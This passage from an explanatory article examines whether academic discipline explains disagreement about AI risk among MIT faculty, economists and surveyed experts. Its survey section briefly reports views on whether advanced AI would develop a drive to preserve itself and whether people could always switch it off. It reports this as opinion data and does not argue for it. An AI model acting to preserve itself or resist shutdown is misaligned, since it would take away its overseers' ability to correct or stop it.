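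The participants specialised in assessing AI risk, and people who see no risk rarely choose that work. Even so, their answers are useful evidence about precautions. They thought modest measures would bring 13 of the 18 risks down to 10 percent or less, a more hopeful finding than the headline.

### How much a person's discipline explains

The disagreement at MIT may stem from differences between professions. Physicists such as Tegmark and Wilczek seem to reason from what the laws of nature allow, roboticists such as Brooks and Rus from how often machines fail, and economists such as Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson from costs and wages.

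The pattern looks weaker when more faculty are included. Hadfield-Menell works in the laboratory that both Brooks and Rus have led, and he signed a statement warning of the risk of extinction from AI. The Center for AI Safety classifies four of the eight MIT professors who signed it as AI scientists. The others are a biologist, a biological engineer, a nuclear engineer and a professor of management.

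Economists disagree just as sharply with one another. Brynjolfsson, who expects large productivity gains, signed the extinction statement. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution answered the economists' statement of July 2026 with "You must be kidding". He was glad nobody had steered the development of the steam engine, and blamed such steering for ruining nuclear power. He and Acemoglu use many of the same economic tools but disagree about whether governments are likely to improve on the market.

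Field's survey supports the same conclusion. When asked whether others overstate catastrophic risks, academics averaged 3.27 on a scale from 1 to 5 and people in industry averaged 3.57. That difference is small compared with the spread of individual answers. Safety researchers averaged only 1.57, but many of them presumably chose the field because they were already worried. The three groups gave similar answers on whether advanced AI would develop a drive to preserve itself. They differed much more on whether people could always switch it off, where safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93.

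A person's discipline seems to predict which danger they notice better than it predicts how worried they are. Esvelt thinks of pandemics, Acemoglu of jobs and political power, and Hadfield-Menell of badly specified goals. Training can also determine what a person counts as good evidence. Brooks gives great weight to how long earlier machines took to reach customers, while Tegmark is willing to reason about a machine nobody has built.

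Acemoglu's profession cannot explain why he dismissed talk of extinction in 2023 but endorsed a ban on superintelligence in 2025, since he was an economist both times. Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group behind the Delphi study, has also studied the economics of automation. He worked with Autor on how it affects wages and helped show that many firms would find it too expensive to automate visual tasks. Although that research might suggest a relaxed view of AI, he called the specialists' estimates "incredibly worrisome" and said that risks at that level would not be tolerated in nuclear power or aviation.
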